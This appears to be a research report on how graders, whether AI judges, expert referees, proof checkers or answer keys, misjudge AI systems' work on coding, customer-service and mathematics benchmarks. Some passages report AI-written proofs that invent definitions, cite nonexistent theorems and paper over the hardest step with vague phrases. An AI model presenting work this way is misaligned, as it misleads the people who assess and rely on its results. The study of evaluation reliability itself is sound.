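All these error rates depend on the tests being right, but audits of SWE-bench have found tests that pass incorrect patches and fail correct ones. This could undermine the main result if strong agents often write correct patches that the tests fail, because judges that rightly accepted those patches would be counted as making false acceptances.

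Li checked this with another model, GPT-5.5, on 489 patches. For each one, Li gave the model the issue, the patch, the fix the project's maintainers had adopted and the tests they had added, but did not tell it whether the patch had passed or what the judges had decided.

GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted (23%). In 18 of these, it judged that the tests might require details the issue didn't mention. It also disagreed with the tests on 86 of 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected (49%). Where the tests and all three judges agreed, it disagreed with them on only 4 of 139 patches (3%).

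So the tests probably explain some of the apparent errors. They don't seem to explain the link with capability, because GPT-5.5 disputed accepted failures about equally often whether the agent was strong or weak (rank correlation −0.003). When Li adjusted the error rates for the disputed cases, average false acceptance fell by only 2 to 4 points, for example from 61% to 57% for GPT-5 mini.

The disputes have a larger effect on the evidence about false rejection. If GPT-5.5's verdicts are correct, about half of the passing patches that most judges rejected did not fix the issue, and the judges were right to reject them. The actual false rejection rates would then be even lower than those in the table.

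But GPT-5.5 is itself an AI judge and may miss the same flaws as the other judges. It might also rate patches higher when they resemble the maintainers' fix. Li prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, who had not assessed any when the study came out.

A smaller part of the study uses human labels from AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,106 attempts at tasks on websites that experts marked as successes or failures. All 15 automatic graders that Li compared accepted the strongest agent's failures more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, and the weakest agent's failures less often. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, but the direction is the same, and faulty software tests can't be the reason.

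### When judges do reject a better system's work

Li's test with customer-service agents produced the kind of reversal the hypothesis predicts, but for a different reason. The benchmark, tau-bench, has an AI agent handle requests from airline and retail customers, and counts an attempt as successful if the company's database ends up in the right state. On the retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%. Three of the four judges overstated Claude's lead. The fourth, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points.

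GPT-6 Sol is far more capable than either agent, so it very likely understood what they had done. Under the company's policy, the agent should not use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. GPT-6 Sol enforced this rule, but the benchmark's own check ignores it. Claude broke the rule an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o broke it 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited the rule in 32% of those rejections. It never cited the rule when rejecting GPT-4o's successful conversations.

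Whether these are false rejections depends on what counts as success. If the customer only needs a refund, GPT-6 Sol was wrong to reject the conversations, but if the company needs its policy followed exactly, the benchmark should not have counted them as successes. Either way, a strict grader can mark better systems down for their habits, even without a capability gap.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a capability gap can reverse the ranking of two models if the grader uses its own answers as the answer key. For example, suppose the grader gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets the same 80 and 15 more right. The grader would score A at 95 and B at 85, because it marks correct answers wrong on the 20 questions it missed.

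| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct answers | 85 | 95 |
| Answers that match the grader's on the 80 questions it gets right | 80 | 80 |
| Answers that match the grader's on the 20 questions it gets wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Score given by the grader | 95 | 85 |

A model loses a mark for every extra question it gets right, because the grader has the wrong answer to that question. The grader scores model A 10 points too high and model B 10 points too low, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

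This example assumes that the models are right whenever the grader is right, and that there are only two possible answers, so a model that makes a mistake always gives the same wrong answer as the grader. Dorner and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 3 was right on 79% of the questions, but the ranking was still badly distorted, though not fully reversed.

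Coding tasks offer some protection against this problem because many different patches can resolve the same issue, so a judge can't simply reject every patch that differs from the one it would have written. This may be one reason strong agents' correct patches did well in Li's study. It would also help explain the extra false rejections that Zhou and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems, which have only one right answer.

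Judges sometimes reject unfamiliar work even when they can see the right answer. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. False acceptances made up 60–65% of the three best judges' errors. This share doesn't give the error rates, but because false acceptances outnumbered false rejections, these judges overstated the accuracy of the models they graded. The false rejections included correct solutions to competition mathematics problems that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

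Those last cases are close to what the hypothesis describes, since the judge rejected work that was correct in an unfamiliar way. But Laddha and colleagues had the judges grade only two models and don't report how many of these rejections each model received. Their results therefore can't show whether such rejections become more common as systems improve.

### Correcting scores with last year's error rates

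A developer might run full tests on one version of an agent to calculate the judge's error rates, then use those rates in the correction formula given earlier, (measured rate − a)/(1 − a − r), to adjust the judge's scores for the next version. Li found that this makes comparisons much worse.

In an invented example, a judge accepts 60% of the flawed patches from an old version of a coding agent and rejects 15% of the correct ones. The new version's mistakes are more convincing, so the judge accepts 70% of its flawed patches and still rejects 15% of its correct ones.

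| | Old version | New version | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Judge's uncorrected score | 75% | 80.5% | 5.5 points |
| Score corrected with the old version's error rates | 60% | 82% | 22 points |

The correction is exact for the old version. For the new version, 30% of the patches are flawed and the judge accepts 10 percentage points more of them than the correction assumes, which adds 3 points to the measured score. The formula divides those 3 points by 1 − 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.25, so the corrected score is off by 12 points. In general, if a change in the error rates adds d to the measured score, the corrected score is off by d/(1 − a − r).

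The divisor is smaller when the judge is worse at telling correct work from flawed work, and a smaller divisor makes the error larger. At GPT-5 mini's median error rates, the divisor is about 0.21, so each point of change produces nearly 5 points of error.

Across Li's 20 pairs of versions and three judges, the correction raised the average error in the measured difference from 3.8 points to 19.5. It made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In about a third of cases it gave impossible success rates, below 0% or above 100%. Part of the increase in error comes from ordinary sampling noise, which the formula also magnifies. But in simulations where the judges treated all agents alike on each task, the correction multiplied the error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data. The size of the problem also depends on the judge. In the partial results for Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose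 only from 3.5 points to 5.2.

### How many true labels a judge can replace

Alternatively, the developer can run the tests on a random sample of the new version's own work and measure the judge's average error. Subtracting that error from the judge's score on all the tasks gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge's error rates have changed since the last version. The more closely the judge's verdicts match the true results, the fewer tasks the developer has to test.

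Dorner and colleagues derived how much a judge can save in this way. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true results, then adding the verdicts is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of true labels (here, test results) by

1/(1 − ρ²).

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, so the factor is at most 2. With such a judge, 100 test results give at most the precision of 200, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

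The limit can be low even when a judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time, because accuracy that high doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are informative. If the model gets 90% of its answers right, a judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. As models improve, a judge has to be more and more accurate just to do better than accepting everything.

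In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor was usually well below 2 and exceeded 2 only when strong models judged much weaker ones. Li's judges helped even less. Adding their verdicts improved estimates of one agent's success rate as much as having about 13% more test results would, and improved comparisons of two versions as much as having 8% more would. The gain is smaller for comparisons because successive versions succeed and fail on mostly the same issues, so the measured difference between them depends only on the few issues where their results differ.

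The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because a judge can then be right more often than the model. The same mathematics also applies to human graders who are less accurate than the system they assess. The method requires some true results, which a developer can get for 80 patches by running the tests, but there is no such check for weapon designs.

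## Mathematicians refereeing AI-written proofs

Li could compare the AI judges' verdicts with test results. Such a check is rarely available in research mathematics, so mathematicians judge proofs by reading them, as Anthropic's experts judge weapon plans. Mathematics should suit this kind of grading better than most fields because specialists largely agree on what counts as a correct proof, and most of what they need to judge one is on the page. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, collected AI-written proofs in three batches during 2026.

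### February: ten problems and no grades

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages or less but had never put the answers online, so an AI system couldn't look them up. The public had about a week to try the questions before the answers came out on 13 February. There was no formal grading scheme. A program can mark numerical answers if the answer key is right, but a question can have several correct proofs, so an expert has to read each attempt.

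AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Moskowitz in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. The organisers found some other solutions nearly impossible to check, and they couldn't always tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. In *First Proof submissions*, OpenAI says it used human judgement to choose the best of a few attempts at some problems. Choosing this way can raise false acceptance, as it did in Zhou's experiment with 16 programs. But the February batch had no official verdicts, so nobody's error rate can be calculated from it.

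### June: blind refereeing of 39 proofs

For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited thirty expert referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) set ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that an expert had already checked. Four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call AI models many times to draft, check and revise an answer: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton.

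The referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each proof, without knowing which system had written it, and rated it as essentially flawless or recommended minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. An editorial board then decided on a single verdict for each proof. A proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions.

The instructions required referees to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. If a proof contained an error, the referees asked themselves whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the repair. If they wouldn't, the proof needed major revisions and failed.

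| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

17 of the 39 proofs passed. ProofCouncil did best, with passing proofs for six of the ten problems. It received only nine verdicts because a series of errors in OpenAI's service left it without an answer to Problem 6.

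The referees recognised good proofs that differed from the human ones. Problem 5 asks whether a heat equation with random noise has at most one stable long-run distribution. Its three authors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it does. ProofCouncil proved it by a different route, with a stronger intermediate result, and all three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Problem 9 asks for a counting interpretation of certain coefficients. Three systems found three different answers, none of which matched the human one, and all three passed. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort. Two systems solved it, and the referees judged both proofs correct and complete.

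This is evidence against the idea that experts reject correct work because they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The referees checked these proofs in much less time than the authors had taken to find them, so they could judge work that they might not have produced. Their job was also easier than grading a superhuman system would be, because they knew the answers and could compare each proof with a human one.

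If all the referees had misjudged a correct proof, the record would show only a rejection. The reasons they gave make this unlikely in most cases. Five of the 19 rejected submissions contained an admission that they were incomplete, and two were attempted proofs of a false statement. For another, the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a step the proof depended on.

### Why AI-written proofs are hard to referee

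Referees can usually assume that a colleague who writes fluently about a subject knows its definitions, but they can't safely assume this of a language model. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or that make a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Abouzaid told the magazine that some of the errors were ones no human who understood the words would make.

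The June reports contain several such errors. In Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates the concept's general definition. In Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and credited it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found no fault in the rest of the proof, which followed trivially from the theorem.

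ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 contained a subtler mistake. It cited a published result as holding everywhere, when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions. That difference was the whole difficulty of the problem. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors said a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. Graders assessing a system across many fields can't be specialists in all of them, so they probably accept a larger share of wrong answers than First Proof's referees did.

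The systems also tended to work through routine steps meticulously but justify the hardest step only with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't support it. A long proof could therefore look thorough while lacking its most important part.

Poor writing, conversely, can make a correct proof look doubtful. One referee flagged an unclear step in UCLA's answer to Problem 2, but the step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. In its answer to Problem 7, the same system used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees worked out what it probably meant and judged the proof correct on that reading. Moskowitz reports that some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. With less time, the referees might well have rejected some of these proofs.

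The referees seldom disagreed sharply. One thought ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1 was essentially flawless and another wanted minor revisions, both of which count as a pass. The editors' summaries describe no proof that one referee passed and another failed. The longest debate was over ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, which relied on a statement it presented as known. One citation for the statement covered only a special case, another was irrelevant, and the statement turned out not to be in the literature. The referees thought the statement was probably true but, after a long search for a proof, concluded that proving it would take substantial work. They argued over whether to reject the submission or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

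### AI judges on the same problems

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses some of the June referees' work to test AI judges on 16 proofs with 24 marked errors. In the paper's method, a model rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. This method found more of the errors than a judge reading the whole proof did, at every level of precision (the share of flagged errors that are real).

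The method runs several checks and accepts a proof only if all of them accept it. This reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. If the judge from the first worked example (30% false acceptance, 10% false rejection) made independent errors on each check, requiring eight acceptances out of eight would let through fewer than 0.01% of flawed proofs (0.30⁸) but reject 57% of correct ones (1 − 0.90⁸). The crossover point would fall from 75% to almost zero. In practice a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so false acceptance would fall less and false rejection would rise less.

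As with Zhou's judge, a model that can solve problems isn't necessarily good at grading solutions. Barkallah and colleagues cite a Gemini model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was right only 50% of the time when grading olympiad proofs.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, tried a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and used an AI verifier to grade its answers. The verifier passed all ten answers, one of them partial. These included the answer to Problem 4, on which the human referees had rejected all four systems. Ansatz may have solved that problem, but they distinguish the verifier's verdicts from expert validation, so Ansatz's ten passes can't be compared with ProofCouncil's six.

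### October: marks below zero

In June, a system lost no marks for a wrong proof, though two or three experts had to read it. For the third batch, First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, the scale ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or higher counted as correct.

Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. Submitting a proof that has probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 marks on average, so a system should submit only if p is above one half. Siege, a harness from Anthropic that uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and got zero for each.

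If AI systems withhold most of their wrong proofs, referees will have fewer to accept by mistake, so a larger share of the referees' errors will be false rejections.

Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised proofs, this time for ten problems whose human solutions were up to 12 pages long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which now used GPT-6 Astra among other models, solved nine for $1,888. Each problem was solved by at least one system. The only system with an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) made major errors in every answer.

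First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had referees score correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work separately. As with the customer-service agents, the result depends on what counts as success. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so if a pass had also required those, it would have scored at most four instead of seven. The same problem arose in June, when ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places without citing it. The solution passed under First Proof's rules, but a journal would probably have rejected it at once.

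### Undecided outputs

ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 is one undecided output, because the referees could neither confirm nor refute the missing statement. Human proofs have caused the same trouble. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, in 2012. The proof was not generally accepted even after it was refereed and published.

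The next table shows how treating undecided proofs differently changes the score. It uses invented numbers for three systems that each write 100 proofs, and assumes the referees are right about every proof they decide. The weakest system's undecided proofs are mostly flawed arguments whose mistake nobody can locate, while the strongest system's are mostly correct arguments that nobody can follow.

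| Correct proofs out of 100 | Confirmed | Refuted | Undecided | Score if undecided proofs count as failures | Score if they count as successes | Score if they are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 42 | 40 (2 correct) | 18% | 58% | 30% |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 30 (20 correct) | 40% | 70% | 57% |
| 90 | 40 | 5 | 55 (50 correct) | 40% | 95% | 89% |

Counting undecided proofs as failures always makes the score too low here, and counting them as successes always makes it too high. Under the first rule, the strongest system scores the same 40% as the middle one, although it is correct 50% more often. The improvement doesn't show in the score because the referees can't settle any of the additional correct proofs.

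Leaving out the undecided proofs biases the score unless they are correct as often as proofs in general. If p is the true success rate, c the share of all proofs that are correct but undecided, and f the share that are flawed but undecided, the score is (p − c)/(1 − c − f). This is too high if undecided proofs are correct less often than proofs in general, as with the weakest system (30% instead of 20%), and too low if they are correct more often, as with the other two systems.

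For the strongest system, the first two rules produce opposite errors. Treating undecided proofs as failures gives a false rejection rate of 50/90, or 56%, and no false acceptances. Treating them as successes gives a false acceptance rate of 5/10, or 50%, and no false rejections. The crossover point is 0% under the first rule and 100% under the second. An assessor can avoid choosing between the rules by reporting both scores. If the decided verdicts are right, the true rate lies between the two scores, here 40% and 95%. In a test of dangerous capability, reporting only the 40% could give false reassurance.

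Mathematicians normally expect the author to supply the proof, so an argument that nobody can confirm doesn't count. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two grading policies for AI-written proofs, one of which departs from this standard. The policy for olympiad solutions treats a missing argument as a substantial error if it is needed and not routine. The policy for expert-level proofs treats a gap as minor, even if the missing part is difficult, as long as the solution states the claim it needs and sketches a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. The same unfinished proof can therefore fail under the olympiad policy and pass under the expert-level one.

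Sometimes the direction of a grader's error is an accident of software. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents searching for proofs, describes a run in which three AI verifiers reviewed an attempt. Two found it wrong. The third returned a technical error, which the program stored as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. The proof was wrong, so the mistake did no harm, but the same error would also have been stored as a rejection if the proof had been correct.

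Because the June test was small, ProofCouncil's score depends heavily on how its missing answer is counted. The score is six out of ten if the answer counts as a failure, six out of nine (67%) if it is left out, and seven out of ten if it counts as a success. The editors thought a success plausible, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had solved the problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on all the others. In October, First Proof wrote that ProofCouncil had solved two more problems than in the previous batch, which implies a June score of seven. From six, the improvement would be three. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* also gives the June score as "six or seven", but attributes the uncertainty to answers on the edge of the pass threshold.

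### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

First Proof's referees judged proofs of problems that people had already solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems, so readers had no human solutions for comparison. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that it had repaired 14 other proofs by 10 October, and note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

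These 17 cases, about 2% of the 722 manuscripts, are a minimum for the number that needed correction, since nobody could have read every manuscript closely in four days. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That leaves roughly 400 for people to read. In June, thirty referees needed two days for 39 short proofs, or about one and a half days of one referee's work per proof. At that rate, 400 papers would take some 600 days of specialists' time, and probably much more without a known solution to compare them with. Many proofs may therefore remain undecided only because nobody has had time to read them.

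The model's success rate depends considerably on whether the unchecked proofs count. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues put the share of the 372 results with a complete machine-checked proof at 42%, or about 156. The model succeeded on 3.9% of the problems if only those count and 9.3% if all 372 do, though the higher figure includes problems on which it solved only special cases. The lower figure is almost certainly too low, because it treats every proof without a complete machine check as a failure.

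Mathematicians' first reactions show little sign that they dismissed the work for being unfamiliar. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected responses within days of the release. Roman Sauer recognised a technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems and called both deeply creative. Tim Santens wrote that he had regarded one of the results as complete science fiction. People who volunteer a reaction aren't a representative sample, and being impressed by a proof isn't the same as checking it. Still, Sauer's response suggests that recognising the parts of a proof may help experts accept it, even if they would never have found it themselves.

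### What a machine-checked proof settles

Many of OpenAI's papers come with code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), this check establishes that the formal statement follows from the given axioms and definitions. People still have to decide whether that statement expresses the intended question and whether the result is new.

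A small slip in the formal statement can change the question. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out the words "greater than 2", the number 2 is a counterexample, because the smallest sum of two primes is 4. Lean would accept a short disproof of the altered statement, but Goldbach's conjecture would remain unsettled. Real mismatches are harder to see. The platform built by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues looks for them by comparing the formal statement with the original for changed domains, added assumptions, omitted cases and weakened conclusions. It also checks for placeholders, which let a proof compile with a step missing.

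Many AI-written proofs can pass a mechanical check without addressing the intended problem. The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on a list of more than 45,000 open problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026), a sceptical blog post, reports that thousands of submissions had passed the mechanical check but needed further review, and that many turned out to address the wrong question. As of 10 October, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) likewise said of a set of ten OpenAI proofs in August that a mathematician still had to compare each formal statement with the open problem.

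Checking a proof by machine removes most of the effect of a capability gap between the AI and its referee. Longer or stranger proofs give a human referee more to understand, but a proof checker such as Lean applies the same rules to each step, whoever wrote it. People need to examine only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. False acceptances then come almost entirely from formal statements that mistranslate the original question, and these don't necessarily become more common as the proofs become more sophisticated.

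A benchmark that accepts only formal proofs, such as those written in Lean, counts a correct proof as a failure if nobody has formalised it. Barkallah and colleagues warn that formal libraries don't cover much of modern research mathematics, and that formalising a result can take experts months or years even with AI assistance. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave each of five models up to $300 per problem to attempt 68 open problems, and formally verified every solution. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Such scores are best read as minimums. As models get better at writing Lean code, they should leave fewer correct proofs unformalised, so this kind of false rejection should become less common, contrary to the hypothesis.

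Checking whether a result is new requires searching the literature. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE reported that the model had found published proofs unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. An assessor who counted those proofs as discoveries would have overstated what the model could do, even though Lean would accept a correct formal version of any of them.

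## Reference answers that marked correct work wrong

First Proof needed thirty referees and two days to judge 39 proofs. Most benchmarks avoid that work by requiring only a final answer and comparing it with a reference answer that someone worked out in advance. Nobody has to follow the system's reasoning, so a system could in principle be far more capable than the people who wrote the benchmark and still get a fair score. But a correct answer will be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong, if the grader doesn't notice that two answers are equivalent, or if a test requires details that the question never mentioned.

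### FrontierMath and its audit

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians, according to the consultancy Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Tiers 1–3 originally had 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

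The system being tested submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression, and gets one point if the answer is correct. The answers are large numbers and complicated mathematical objects, chosen so that the grader would accept a guess less than 1% of the time.

Early human reviews suggested that about one FrontierMath problem in 20 needed correcting. Faults in individual problems then came to light as models improved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two Tier 4 problems fixed in January 2026. In one, the grading program was faulty, and re-grading old answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI also found a misstated problem among its public examples, where several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

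The full audit came that spring. In a notice of 11 May on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, the organisation reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid, but had people review the problems before it changed any scores. On 12 June it released a second version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the changes:

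| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

That is about eight times the early estimate. One likely reason is that few people can solve such a problem from scratch, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution instead can easily miss the same mistake the author missed. Tier 4 had slightly fewer errors, even though its problems are harder.

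Some of the 147 faulty problems may have had correct reference answers, since the error can also be in the question or the grading program, as in the January cases. The effect on the score is often the same, because a correct answer to a misstated question won't match the reference answer to the intended question.

### Why a wrong key costs the strongest systems most

Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong, these are spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and no wrong answer from the system ever matches one of them. A system with true success rate p then gets credit only where it is right and the key is right too, so its measured success rate is

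p(1 − e).

The net bias is −pe. The next table uses e = 40%, which is close to FrontierMath's rate.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Net bias | Share of rejected answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | −4 points | 4% |
| 50% | 30% | −20 points | 29% |
| 90% | 54% | −36 points | 78% |

In the earlier formula, the false acceptance rate a is zero and the false rejection rate r is e for every system. The crossover point is therefore zero, and the key never overstates a system's accuracy. The understatement grows only because a stronger system has more correct answers that can be marked wrong. If the faulty keys were concentrated on the hardest problems, the understatement would grow faster, because weak systems would rarely answer those problems correctly.

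Every system loses the same proportion of its score, so the ranking stays the same. This is consistent with the FrontierMath results that Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), where all models scored higher on the second version and their ranking was similar.

No system, however capable, can score above 1 − e. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 in April 2026. A perfect system could have expected at most about 57%, but a reader would have taken the score to mean that GPT-5.5 Pro failed on nearly half the problems.

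On a test of dangerous capability, such a ceiling could make a system look safer than it is. If the threshold is 80% and a tenth of the reference answers are wrong, a system must answer 89% of the questions correctly to reach it. If more than a fifth are wrong, no system can reach it.

### Checking the rise from 35% to 73%

GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, a rise that the consultancy Digital Applied attributes mostly to the audit's corrections. We can check this with the formula, since dividing an old score by 1 − e gives the expected score once the errors are gone. The new scores below come from LM Council, a leaderboard that Digital Applied quotes, and the margins match one standard error.

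| System and tier | Old score | Expected after correction | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 57% | 72.5% ± 7.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tier 4 | 39.6% | 64% | 78.0% ± 6.5 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician, Tier 4 | 48% | 77% | 75.6% ± 6.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 91% | 87.7% ± 1.9 |

The formula fits Google's system well, although that system's old run had no limit on computing power and so isn't strictly comparable. The formula also comes close for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3. For GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, it accounts for about 22 of the 37 points.

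Counting problems gives a stricter check on whether the corrections alone explain the higher scores. Epoch AI keeps two Tier 4 problems public and tests models on the rest, which numbered 48 before the audit and 41 after it. GPT-5.5's old score is 17 out of 48, and its new score corresponds to 29 out of 40. The audit corrected at most 12 of the private problems that it kept. Even if all 17 old successes were on problems that the audit left unchanged, GPT-5.5 would have needed to solve all 12 corrected problems to reach 29 without any new successes on the unchanged ones. That would be surprising for a model that had failed 12 of the other 29. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 19 to 32, a gain of 13, so it must have solved at least one unchanged problem that it had failed before.

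Some of the rise therefore has another cause, probably ordinary variation between runs or a change in settings. Results vary a good deal from run to run. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's Tier 4 score as 27.1%, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten more runs. The corrections still explain the largest part of the rise. The 35% figure was very probably wrong as a measure of the true success rate, but the difference between 35% and 73% is not an exact measure of the key's error.

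Leaderboards can also keep old scores after a benchmark is corrected. The one on LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* page lists GPT-5.5 Pro's old score of 39.6% alongside other models' scores on the new version. That puts it eleventh, below Qwen3.8 Max at 46.3%. Its new score of 78.0% would tie it with Gemini 4 Argon for seventh.

By the autumn, according to the same leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol had solved all the private Tier 4 problems, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 95.0%. Scores this high are also evidence that the answer key is accurate. If a model matches 40 of 41 reference answers, at most one of them is wrong, assuming that models' wrong answers don't match errors in the key. The earlier scores couldn't show this, since a score of 52% is compatible with errors in nearly half the key. But AI helped correct the key, which weakens this evidence. If the AI reviewers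 and the later models share a mistaken belief, they may agree on a wrong answer.

### When a system repeats the author's mistake

The formula needs another term for systems that give the wrong answer the key expects. Let m be the probability that the system does this on a problem with a faulty key. The measured success rate becomes

p(1 − e) + me,

and the net bias becomes e(m − p). The score is too high if the system repeats authors' mistakes more often than it gets such problems right.

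A system can't both be right and repeat the author's mistake on the same problem, so m is at most 1 − p. Wrong keys therefore always understate the accuracy of a system that is right more than half the time. Suppose 40% of the keys are wrong (e = 40%). A system that is right 10% of the time and repeats the author's mistake 30% of the time scores 6% + 12% = 18%, which is 8 points too high. A system that is right 90% of the time can repeat the mistake at most 10% of the time, so it scores at most 54% + 4% = 58%, which is at least 32 points too low. A faulty answer key can thus produce the shift from overstatement to understatement that the hypothesis predicts, without any grader misunderstanding anything.

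A system might repeat an author's mistake because the mistake is a natural one, or because it has seen the author's answers. The second possibility is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI paid for its development. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has all 290 private problems from the old Tiers 1–3 and solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to Digital Applied. If a model had learned the solutions anyway, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, including those with wrong answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign of copying.

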